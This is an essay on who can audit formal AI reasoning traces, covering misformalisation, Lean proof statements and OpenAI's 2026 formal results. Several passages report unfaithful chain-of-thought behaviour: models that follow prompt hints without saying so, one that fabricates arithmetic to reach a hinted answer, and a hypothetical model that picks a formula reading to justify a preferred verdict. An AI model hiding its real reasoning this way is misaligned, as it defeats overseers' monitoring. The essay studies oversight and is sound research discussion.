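# Who can audit formal reasoning traces that are faithful but hard to read

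## What it means to audit a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is a record of the steps by which an AI system got from a question to an answer. The most common kind is the chain of thought, ordinary prose that a language model writes before it answers. A formal trace records reasoning in a language with exact rules, such as a program, a logical formula or a machine-checked proof. Exact rules let a computer check such a record mechanically, but human oversight of formal reasoning depends on whether people can check it too, and which people can.

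Early advocates of exact traces assumed that the person asking the question would check the trace. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes a question-answering system built at DeepMind around a definition of a valid trace from textbook logic. A trace starts from a context, a set of given statements. Each step consists of a selection of statements and one inference from them. The trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the context or an earlier inference, and valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its selection. Creswell and Shanahan expected that users could then spot mistakes and decide for themselves whether a conclusion was justified. This was reasonable because the steps were short English sentences about matters like runways and air traffic. But the definition doesn't require that anyone can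 read the trace. If the same sentences were rewritten in symbols, the trace would be just as valid, but most of the people who might have spotted a mistake could no longer follow it.

The question has become more pressing because prose traces are getting harder to rely on. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) collect recent admissions from developers. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor, though still legible. Models now also produce formal traces in serious work. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines one case, in which an internal OpenAI model produced mathematical arguments and then rewrote the results in Lean, a language for machine-checked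 proofs.

### Programs, formulas and proofs

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A logical formula is a statement in symbols with fixed meanings. Take an invented hospital rule: no patient may receive drug A together with drug B unless a doctor has approved it. One way to put this in symbols is

∀p (A(p) ∧ B(p) → Approved(p))

The formula means that every patient who receives A and receives B has an approval. Translating the hospital's sentence from ordinary language into a formal language is called formalisation. This formalisation is wrong because it includes no reference to time, so a computer applying it would report a violation for a patient who took A in March and B in October. A well-formed formal statement that doesn't mean what its writer intended is called a misformalisation.

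A specification is a formal statement of what a system must do or what a theorem claims. For a program that sorts lists, it might be a postcondition, which is a formal condition that the program's output must satisfy. This one would require the output to be in ascending order and have the same items as the input. Without the requirement to have the same items, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

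A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs and the computer checks each step. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this checking. Users rarely write for the kernel directly. They use tactics, automated commands that search for a proof or fill in routine parts of it. The Lean manual explains that a bug in a tactic does not endanger the result, because whatever the tactic produces still has to pass the kernel's check. The manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, calls this design principle the de Bruijn criterion: the part that everyone must trust should be small and separate from everything else.

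The kernel determines whether a proof establishes the formal statement, and the Lean manual tells users to treat the statement's meaning as a separate question. So a person must still read part of a formal trace, called the audit surface, after the machine has checked the rest. Engineers can shrink the audit surface, for example by putting theorem statements in short files separate from their proofs. This makes the reading more manageable, but *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out that someone still has to do it.

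### Faithful, plausible and intelligible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports how the answer was reached, and plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction for language technology in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) and complained that researchers kept conflating the two.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who examined the internal computation of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked for its method, it said it had added the digits and carried the one, a plausible account that omits part of what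 the model did.

The reverse case can also occur in the hospital example. A program applies the formula to ten thousand records, flags one patient, and logs every formula it used and in what order. The log is faithful because those operations produced the flag. An explanation is intelligible to a given reader if that reader can use it to predict, check or dispute the result. The patient can't use the log to do any of these, so it is not intelligible to the patient.

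Whether a trace is intelligible therefore depends on both the trace and the reader. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) notes that an explanation that is useless to an ordinary user may be extremely helpful to a developer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind score prose traces separately for legibility, meaning whether the user who asked the question can follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether all the necessary steps are there. A trace in a language foreign to the user gets the lowest mark for legibility, but it can still get full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step. Most people reading a formal trace are in the same position as that user.

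Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly than "truly reports". Changing any step must change the answer, and the answer must depend on the stated steps and not on some omitted factor. The account must include every causally important factor, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field. Barez and colleagues partly concede that the last requirement fits poorly with the others, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. It seems better to keep soundness separate from faithfulness. A faithful trace may accurately record a mistake, which is a large part of the reason to audit one.

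The faithfulness of prose traces is hard to establish. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so researchers use indirect tests whose conclusions vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem. Formal traces have an advantage because, if a program runs and its output is the answer, then the program produced the answer. But the program's text does not explain why a language model wrote that program rather than another. Proofs are a stranger case, because a valid proof justifies its theorem however the model found it.

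### Three kinds of reader

A formal specialist is trained in the formal language. A domain expert knows the subject but not the language. A lay reader knows neither. For the hospital rule, these might be a logician, a pharmacist and the patient. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) similarly divides the audience for explanations into engineers who know little of the domain, domain experts, and the people who receive the decision.

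To catch the missing time limit, a reader has to understand both the formula and how the drugs are used. The logician can see that the formula doesn't mention time, but has no particular reason to think it should. The pharmacist knows that doses seven months apart don't count as "together", but can't see that the formula treats them as if they did.

These categories are coarse. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to placing people on a single scale from novice to expert. They distinguish formal, textbook knowledge from instrumental knowledge of how to apply it and personal knowledge from lived experience. They also classify knowledge by whether it concerns machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. On this view, a patient who has had a bad drug interaction knows something that the logician may not. The labels also depend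 on the trace, since someone who writes ordinary software every day may be a lay reader of a Lean proof about geometry. They are still useful as shorthand because a reader's ability to audit a formal trace depends heavily on knowing its language.

### How to score an audit

In an audit, a person checks a trace to reach a justified decision to accept or reject it. The auditor need not redo everything. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* allows that an audit may examine the evidence for a proof without reconstructing every line. A decision that is right only by luck is not justified, however, and a single verdict cannot show whether luck was involved. To find out whether people can audit, a researcher has to give them many traces, some correct and some wrong, and count how often they judge correctly.

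An audit should be scored on both the share of wrong traces that the reader catches and the false alarm rate, where a false alarm is a correct trace that the reader marks as wrong. These should be reported separately, because the overall percentage of right verdicts doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Three imaginary readers, each checking the same batch of 100 traces, 10 of them wrong, illustrate the problem.

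| Reader | Wrong traces caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 90) | Right verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Reads carefully | 8 | 18 | 80 |

The reader who accepts everything gets the best overall score but is useless as an auditor, because they catch no errors. *Deceptively simple*, a paper on lie detection, describes the same problem, in which people who tend to believe what they hear score above 50% whenever most of the statements are true. In auditing a trace, the equivalent is acceptance bias, the tendency to judge a statement correct whether or not it is.

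Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a reader's ability from this sort of bias. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual formula for ability, or sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In an audit, H is the share of wrong traces caught and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The careful reader has H = 0.8 and F = 0.2, so d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The coin-tosser has 0.5 for both, so d′ = 0. Anyone who rejects 30% of traces at random also gets zero, because they reject 30% of both the wrong traces and the correct ones. Bias is how much evidence the reader wants before objecting, and this threshold changes with the consequences of each decision. An auditor who hears complaints about every delay but seldom hears about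 a missed error will probably let more traces through.

Any score also needs a comparison with guessing. Guessing scores 50% on yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer and 25% on questions with four options. In the batch above, always giving the more common verdict scores 90%. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors only if those monitors detect it more accurately than a baseline on cases set aside for the test. They treat monitorability as separate from whether the trace is visible and whether it is faithful, and require separate evidence for each.

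*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight, which it counts as effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. The careful reader does well by that standard. Of the 74 traces this reader accepts, 2 are wrong, compared with 10 in 100 for the reader who accepts everything. But the careful reader also rejects 18 good traces, and such mistakes become more common as the AI system improves. If only 10 traces in 1,000 are wrong, an equally skilled reader rejects 206, of which just 8 are wrong, so colleagues might reasonably start ignoring the reader's objections.

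### Feeling of understanding and tested performance

Asking readers whether an explanation made sense to them is easier than testing them, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures its plausibility. The same holds for a reader's sense of having followed a trace, which can be just as strong when the trace contains an error. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people who receive an explanation want to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. A test of intelligibility therefore has to give readers a task, such as predicting the result for a new case or finding a planted error. Experiments on explanations have found that readers' ratings and their performance can diverge.

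Users' performance can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. When the answer is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon perform better with these highlights than without them, but would learn nothing about how the system reasons. A test of auditing should therefore not let readers use tidiness to judge correctness. If the wrong traces in an experiment are also the untidy ones, readers can score well by rejecting untidy traces, but this method will fail when a tidy trace contains a mistake.

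### Widening and narrowing oversight

A formal trace widens oversight if it lets more people reach a justified verdict on the AI system's answer than a prose explanation of the same answer would, and narrows oversight if it lets fewer.

Publishing a trace does not by itself widen the group of people who can audit it, since only a few hundred may be able to use it. Checking more work does not widen the group either if the same few people do all the checking, though the extra output may be valuable. The reader's verdict must also be able to affect the outcome. In its guidance on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes and is not merely symbolic (EDPS (2025)).

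It is harder to account for the readers who lose access when a formal trace replaces a prose one. Many people who could follow the prose cannot follow the formal trace. But if the prose was plausible and unfaithful, some of them were accepting answers for reasons that had little to do with how the system worked, so their verdicts were not justified. A fair count of who can audit must exclude these readers from both the prose and the formal totals, and performance tests are needed to find out how many there were.

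## What the machine checks and what it leaves to a person

### Why people turn to formal traces

Anyone who reads English can follow a chain of thought, but that helps an auditor little if the model reached its answer some other way. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint in the prompt that suggests an answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer. A faithful chain of thought would mention the hint in those cases.

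Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier tests had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements about 87.5% of the time in the models' reasoning, but only about 28.6% of the time in the answers they gave the user.

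These rates are rough. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But even the best model in Young's test failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten, and a reader can't tell from the text which cases those were.

Many researchers rely on such text anyway. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that had at least eight pages and mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in their abstracts. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort extracts from each paper by how much the paper relied on the chain of thought as an explanation. In 217 papers (21.7%), a central claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's reasoning. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems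 (14 of 37), though these samples are small.

A formal trace is appealing because, when a computer executes it to get the answer, the trace can't be an explanation the model made up afterwards.

### From a question to a formula to an answer

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern. *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes one that works in three stages. An invented rule can illustrate each stage. It grants a benefit to people "resident five years and over 65 or disabled", and the applicant is a disabled 40-year-old who has been resident for two years.

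In the first stage, a language model translates the problem into a symbolic language. Its prompt explains the grammar of that language and gives a few worked examples. Let R mean that the applicant has been resident for five years, O that the applicant is over 65, D that the applicant is disabled, and B that the applicant gets the benefit. The model might write the rule as

B ↔ R ∧ (O ∨ D)

and add the facts that R is false, O is false and D is true. The double arrow means "if and only if". The English rule doesn't actually say that nobody else gets the benefit, so the double arrow is already a decision by the translator. With a one-way arrow, a solver would report this applicant's case as unknown instead of refusing it.

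In the second stage, a solver works out whether B is true without using the language model. The solver is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Pan and colleagues used four solvers for different kinds of problem, including Prover9 for first-order logic and Z3 for sets of constraints. In the third stage, a fixed rule or another call to a language model turns the solver's output back into English, in this case "the applicant does not qualify."

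Sometimes the model writes a formula that breaks the grammar, so the solver can't run it. Logic-LM can then send the error message back to the model and ask for a correction. If the solver still can't run the formula, Logic-LM falls back on an ordinary chain of thought.

In the other system, from *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes a mixture of English comments and code, and an interpreter or planner executes the code. The comments break the question into smaller ones and show which depend on which. For the benefit rule, they might include separate questions about whether the applicant has been resident for five years, is over 65, and is disabled, followed by a question about whether the applicant qualifies, which is marked as depending on the first three. Lyu and colleagues hoped comments like these would help users who can't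 program.

Both groups also wanted more accurate answers, and got them. When Lyu and colleagues had the model work out the answer itself instead of using the solver, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 50.8 percentage points. Pan and colleagues found that their method's advantage over ordinary chains of thought generally grew with the number of deductive steps, since a solver handles extra steps more easily than a language model does.

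Later systems kept the basic design and tried to make the translation more reliable. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LINC, which produces several translations of the same problem and takes a majority vote. This should help with random slips, but not when most of the translations share the same misreading. The survey still lists brittle translation and the loss of information during translation into symbols as basic weaknesses of these systems.

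An auditor also has to find out whether anything executed the trace. In *Watch Your Steps*, Cohen and Cohen (2024) had a language model write what looks like the log of a Python program, with named functions, inputs and outputs. There was no program, so the model predicted everything in the log, including the final answer. More than 99% of the steps were well formed, and the format let researchers test whether a step depended only on its stated inputs. But the format doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from the steps, and someone looking at the log alone might easily assume that it does.

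### One rule, two flawless derivations

The phrase "resident five years and over 65 or disabled" has two readings. In the first, every applicant must have five years' residence and be either over 65 or disabled. In the second, the residence condition applies only to people over 65, and disabled people qualify however long they have been resident. Each reading has its own formula, and a solver can evaluate both for the same applicant.

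| | R ∧ (O ∨ D) | (R ∧ O) ∨ D |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | R false, O false, D true | R false, O false, D true |
| Inside the brackets | O ∨ D is true | R ∧ O is false |
| Whole formula | false ∧ true = false | false ∨ true = true |
| Verdict | Refuse | Grant |

Neither derivation contains a mistake, so a person who checked every line of either one would approve it. Whether they approved a refusal or a grant would depend on which trace they were given.

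The difference is also easy to miss in testing. The formulas disagree on only two of the eight combinations of R, O and D, those in which the applicant is disabled and has not been resident for five years. If an office tests its software only on past applicants who had been resident for longer than that, the two versions will always agree.

In code the choice can be almost invisible. A programmer, or a language model, might copy the English word for word into Python:

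`resident and over_65 or disabled`

Python groups "and" before "or", so this line has the second meaning, and the applicant gets the benefit. A reader who doesn't know that convention sees the original sentence with underscores and has no reason to object. The comments that Lyu and colleagues' system adds might not help, because the final question depends on the same three earlier questions under both readings, and the same comments could accompany either version of the code. Nothing in their main experiments forced the comments and the code to agree.

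### What the guarantee covers

The model translates the question Q into formal text T(Q), and the solver S computes the system's answer, S(T(Q)). If the solver has no bugs, this answer follows from T(Q). That is a stronger guarantee than Creswell and Shanahan could give for their English traces, which were valid only if a language model had drawn each inference correctly.

The guarantee begins at T(Q) and covers nothing before it. A trace can be faithful even when the problem formulation is wrong, although Pan and colleagues write that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". The traces in both columns of the table are faithful, because in each case the formula produced the verdict. A bad formulation instead breaks the connection between the verdict and the question somebody asked.

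Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. 79.9% of its formulas ran, and 80.4% of those led to the right answer. Most of the remaining fifth were presumably translation errors, since the solver wasn't making the mistakes. Sending error messages back to the model raised the share of formulas that ran to 85.8%, but accuracy among them slipped to 79.9%. This makes sense, because the error messages concern grammar and a misformalisation is grammatical. In one case GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote Dan > Eve where the problem required the opposite. Current models surely translate better than this 2023 model, but the solver's guarantee still doesn't cover the translation.

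On questions from a law school admission test, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formulas ran before any correction. About two-thirds of Logic-LM's answers in that experiment therefore came from the fallback, an ordinary chain of thought with no guarantee. A user of such a system would need to know which kind of trace each answer came from.

A correct answer doesn't show that the trace is sound either. Lyu and colleagues showed crowd workers traces that had led to correct answers and asked whether each trace was itself correct. The workers approved more than 90% of the traces for mathematics, robot planning and sports questions, but only 66.7% for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for general knowledge. With only two possible answers, a bad trace will often reach the right one. For example, the system correctly answered yes when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's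 success, but its trace included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. The solver could not detect the error because it treats the facts it receives as true.

Some of the workers' objections were mistaken. Lyu and colleagues reviewed the rejected traces and judged that the workers were wrong in 8.3% of the rejections on StrategyQA, 41.7% on questions about dates, and all of them on questions about family relationships. In the date questions, workers wrongly thought that the code misused a Python library, or complained that there was a better way to get the answer. In the family questions, the solver applied a fixed table of rules about relatives, and workers pointed out that, for example, your child's grandmother may be your mother-in-law and not your mother. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a known ambiguity in the data and count the rejections as errors. I think it's more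 natural to say that the workers noticed a formal rule that doesn't fit real families, as an auditor should.

How the model chooses a formula also stays hidden, which is why Lyu and colleagues call the translation stage opaque. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and worked backwards from the hint, inventing arithmetic to reach it. A model could choose a formula the same way. If something in the prompt inclined it to refuse the applicant, it could pick the reading under which the applicant fails, and the solver would then derive the refusal without error.

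### Fetzer's argument and the regress

A dispute in the late 1980s bears on whether a machine could check the translation as well. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare had held that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer denied this in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine is part of a physical system, whose behavior can be known only through experience and therefore with uncertainty. He was also answering De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had attacked program proofs on the different ground that nobody would read them.

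Fetzer's argument concerned the gap between a program and a physical computer. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* extends the argument to the gap between a formal statement and what somebody meant by it. A derivation connects only formal objects to one another, so it cannot establish that a formula matches an intention.

Trying to get round this leads to what the paper calls the grounding regress. Suppose the benefits office wants a mechanical check that R ∧ (O ∨ D) captures its rule. Such a check can only compare one formal text with another, so someone must first write the rule in formal terms. If a second translator does this and also produces R ∧ (O ∨ D), a solver can prove that the two formulas are equivalent. But the office still doesn't know whether either formula matches the rule, and a third translation would leave it with the same question. The regress ends only when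 someone judges, without proof, that a formula means what the rule means.

### Judgement without proof

Fetzer's argument seems right about proof, but how much it matters depends on whether anyone needed a proof of the match. Verification researchers replied in a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*, complaining that he had wrongly assumed the purpose of their work was to provide an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise made the more useful reply in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He agreed that there is usually no way to prove that a mathematical model fits the thing it models, but pointed out that this is true of all applied mathematics, and that people can still have good reasons to believe in the fit. Sometimes they understand the thing well because they built it. More often they use the model to make predictions and check whether they come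 true.

Barwise was writing about physical computers, but his second kind of evidence also applies to intentions. If the formula R ∧ (O ∨ D) is right, the people who wrote the benefit rule would want to turn away a disabled person with two years' residence. Someone can test this by asking them one question. If they are appalled, the formula is wrong, and if they say they intended this, it has passed a test that the other formula fails. Their answer is good evidence but not proof, since they could be confused or misremember.

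Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes a similar argument about software. He thinks that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would stop testing a program once it had been verified, and he shows that real projects don't stop. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full formal proof, still test the verified code, partly to confirm that the interface is what they intended.

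Paulson points out that a short drive can tell a driver a lot about a car, whereas a computer system may work beautifully and then fail under one very particular condition. Testing the benefit rule has the same problem on a small scale, because the two formulas agree in six of the eight possible cases. Given both formulas, a solver can search for a case where they differ. The solver can't determine which reading is correct, so a person has to decide what the result should be in that case. This works only if somebody has thought of the second reading.

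*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* says that the regress must end in an unaided human judgement. Its argument shows only that the regress must end in something other than a derivation, and a language model's opinion would also qualify. Amster (2026), in *claimcheck*, describes a tool that uses model opinions in this way. One model translates the formal text back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model judges whether the translation and the requirement guarantee the same thing. To measure how well such judges do, Amster assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts, each labelled as matching or not. In a third of the pairs, the formal text has been rewritten without changing its meaning, so that a judge can't score well just by spotting signs of editing.

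If a judge does well on such a test, there is some reason to trust its next verdict, just as a track record is a reason to trust a person. But the regress remains. The labels came from running code, proofs or existing benchmarks, and these count as evidence about meaning only if somebody has already decided what a requirement meant. *FCP* (2026), which describes another system for checking whether a verified specification means what the request means, notes that language models acting as judges favour text they generated themselves and that adversarial content can sway them. If one model writes the formula and a similar model judges it, both may well misread the rule in the same way.

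Another design keeps the final comparison formal. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VERIMED, a system for checking medical-device requirements. It translates a requirement into formulas, has a language model translate the formulas back into English, translates that English into formulas again, and uses a solver to check whether the two sets of formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the meaning changed during translation. Suppose the system starts from R ∧ (O ∨ D), describes it as "resident five years and over 65 or disabled", and reads that description back as (R ∧ O) ∨ D. The solver would detect the mismatch, exposing the ambiguity. But if the model's English is clearer than the original rule, the check will pass for either formula, including one the office never intended, because the solver compares the model's first reading only with the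 model's paraphrase of that reading.

All of these checks are fallible, and so is a person's reading. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that direct human evaluation can miss subtle bugs. A machine audit in the paper flagged bugs at least once in 80 of 161 reference specifications. The paper also describes a problem that better checking can't remove, because someone has to choose a single interpretation of an ambiguous description before anyone can formalise it. The officials who wrote the benefit rule may never have thought about disabled newcomers. If so, they had no intention for either formula to match, and someone with authority over the rule has to decide how it applies to them.

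## Checking that a formal theorem states the intended question

Mathematicians are usually in a better position than the officials who wrote the benefit rule. By the time someone settles a well-known conjecture, specialists have written papers about it for years and largely agree on what it means, so there is normally a right answer to whether a formal statement matches the conjecture. Recent releases of machine-checked mathematics show that this answer can still be hard to find.

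### What the reader still has to read

In Lean, the audit surface consists of the theorem statement and every definition under it. Suppose a file ends with this theorem:

there are infinitely many n such that IsPrime(n) and IsPrime(n + 2)

It looks like the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by two. But IsPrime is only a name, and higher up the file might contain this definition:

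IsPrime(n) means that some number strictly between 1 and n does not divide n

The programmer should have written that n is greater than 1 and that *no* number strictly between 1 and n divides it. Under the faulty definition, every number from 3 up is "prime" because n − 1 doesn't divide n, so the theorem becomes trivial. The kernel would correctly accept its proof, but a reader who looked only at the theorem would think the file settled a famous conjecture.

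Definitions from a shared library are safer than local ones, which are written for a single file. Many people have read the definition of prime numbers in Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, and used it in other proofs, so a mistake in it would probably have come to light. A local definition hasn't been tested this way, so an auditor has to work out what it means and compare it with the usual definition.

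The auditor also has to know what the proof assumes. Lean users can add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, and can leave gaps marked with the word "sorry". Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, thought that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so these are easy to find. Rute also warned about inconsistent variables placed before a theorem. If a theorem assumes a number greater than 5 and less than 3, anything follows, because no such number exists. Real cases would be harder to notice, since the conflicting assumptions might be many lines apart and each might look reasonable.

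### A short text for a rare reader

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs.

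The release followed good practice. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article on the release by the technology company noze, reports that the main files had no gaps and used only Mathlib's three standard axioms. OpenAI also put the main statements in twelve short files, separate from the proofs. The program Comparator can use these files to confirm, with an independent kernel, that each full proof establishes exactly the statement in its short file. Anyone checking the translation therefore had to read twelve statements instead of a 249-page manuscript.

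Maher Kallel, a strategy consultant, and Mohamed El Louadi, who works at a management school in Tunis, measured the files for *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. They are not mathematicians and take no position on whether the results are correct, but they could count bytes and definitions without taking one. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement for the most disputed result, on Connes's rigidity conjecture, was 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

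Very few people are qualified to check those lines, because of what they contain. Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 local definitions across the twelve files, supporting 38 theorem statements. The files on multicolour Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups needed only 3 local definitions each, while the one on spherical codes had 60. The count is crude, as they acknowledge, because one definition may take a minute to check and another a week.

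The Connes file had 22, and the conjecture itself shows why they are hard to check. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. From any countable group Γ, mathematicians can build an object called its group von Neumann algebra, written L(Γ). Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra, so some information about the group can be lost. Alain Connes conjectured that nothing is lost if the group has two properties. It must be ICC, which means that the group is infinite and that, for every element g except the identity, the expression hgh⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as h varies. It must also have Kazhdan's property (T), a condition on how the group can act on Hilbert spaces, which are generalisations of ordinary space that may have infinitely many dimensions. For a group Γ with both properties, the conjecture is that

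L(Λ) ≅ L(Γ) implies Λ ≅ Γ

where ≅ means that two objects have the same structure.

OpenAI's file contained its own definitions of ICC, property (T), the group von Neumann algebra, and what it means for two such algebras to have the same structure. As with the logician and the pharmacist in the drug example, a Lean programmer can read these definitions and a specialist in von Neumann algebras knows what they should be, but few people can do both. Here each would need years of training to do the other's part.

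Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. This would help, but the library often lacks the definitions needed. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) judged that Mathlib had all the definitions needed to state the main theorem for only 40 of 207 recent papers from a leading journal. So at least some of OpenAI's 218 definitions were probably unavoidable.

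OpenAI labeled the files "agent-reviewed" in their metadata. Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert had checked whether the formal statements matched the intended questions, though they add that the label doesn't prove that nobody read them. They contrast the release with OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, when a group of mathematicians published a human-checked version of the argument on the day of the announcement. (They name five mathematicians, whereas noze counts nine signatures.) They think mathematicians accepted the May result so quickly because people had checked it.

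That explanation is plausible, but the comparison makes human checking look faster than it was. According to noze, mathematicians had started reading the May proof before it was announced, because OpenAI had sent it to them privately. In August there were also ten results to read at once.

### How a statement can miss its question

A formal statement can go wrong through the order of its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". Kallel and El Louadi take their example from the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales led a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof. Infinite space is awkward to work with, so the project used a statement about finite regions: inside a large ball of radius r, the density of a packing is at most

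π/√18 + c/r

The extra term c/r allows for effects at the edge of the region, and it shrinks as r grows. In 2017 a mathematician named Scharf observed that Hales had let the constant c depend on the packing, when the intended statement required a single constant for all packings. The two versions differ only in word order:

- for every packing there is a c such that, for every r, the bound holds
- there is a c such that, for every packing and every r, the bound holds

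If c = 10 works for all packings, then at radius 1,000 no packing can exceed π/√18 by more than 0.01. If c depends on the packing, a different packing might have c = 100, which allows an excess of 0.1 at the same radius. The difference matters to someone who wants a uniform bound at a given radius. Either version is enough for Kepler's traditional conjecture, which concerns the density of one packing as r grows without limit, because c/r then goes to zero however large c is.

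The example also shows that people sometimes replace a question on purpose. Hales openly chose the finite version because it was easier to formalise, so someone has to check by ordinary reasoning that the traditional conjecture follows from it. That check takes only a sentence here, but in other cases it could require substantial mathematics.

A formal statement can also cover a narrower domain than the original question. Lean sorts mathematical objects into levels called universes to prevent paradoxes about collections that contain themselves. The definition of property (T) in OpenAI's Connes file covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, whereas the usual definition covers all Hilbert spaces. A group might in principle satisfy the file's definition but not the usual one.

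Kallel and El Louadi leave it to an expert to decide whether the restriction matters. The restriction seems harmless. A countable group can move a vector to only countably many places, all in a subspace small enough to have a copy in the lowest universe. If the larger space contained a violation of property (T), one of these smaller spaces would too. This argument is routine for a specialist, but a reader who knew only Lean would have no obvious way to find it.

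Custom definitions cause trouble more directly, as in the twin prime example, and claims about computation often need many of them. One of OpenAI's results is that the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target, is hard to solve even approximately. To state this in Lean, the model wrote 40 local definitions, including its own versions of Turing machines (idealised computers) and NP (the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly).

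Whether a problem counts as hard can depend on how a formal definition encodes the input. For example, a number n can be factored by trying every possible divisor up to √n. Computer scientists consider this method slow because they measure running time against the number of digits in n, and √n grows exponentially with that number. If a definition measured running time against n itself, the same method would count as fast. A hardness theorem that used this definition could be proved correctly without showing whether any real encryption was safe.

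### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Disproving Connes's conjecture requires two different groups that have both properties and the same von Neumann algebra. OpenAI's formal theorem goes further and states that there is an infinite family of such groups, no two of which have the same structure.

A critique appeared within a day, according to Kallel and El Louadi. It argued that the groups in OpenAI's construction are not ICC, which would mean they are not counterexamples. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commentator on the social network Mathstodon, quoted the critique's abstract. In it, the critics reported tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean, finding two independent ways it failed, and formalising both objections in Lean with no gaps. They concluded that the conjecture "remains open".

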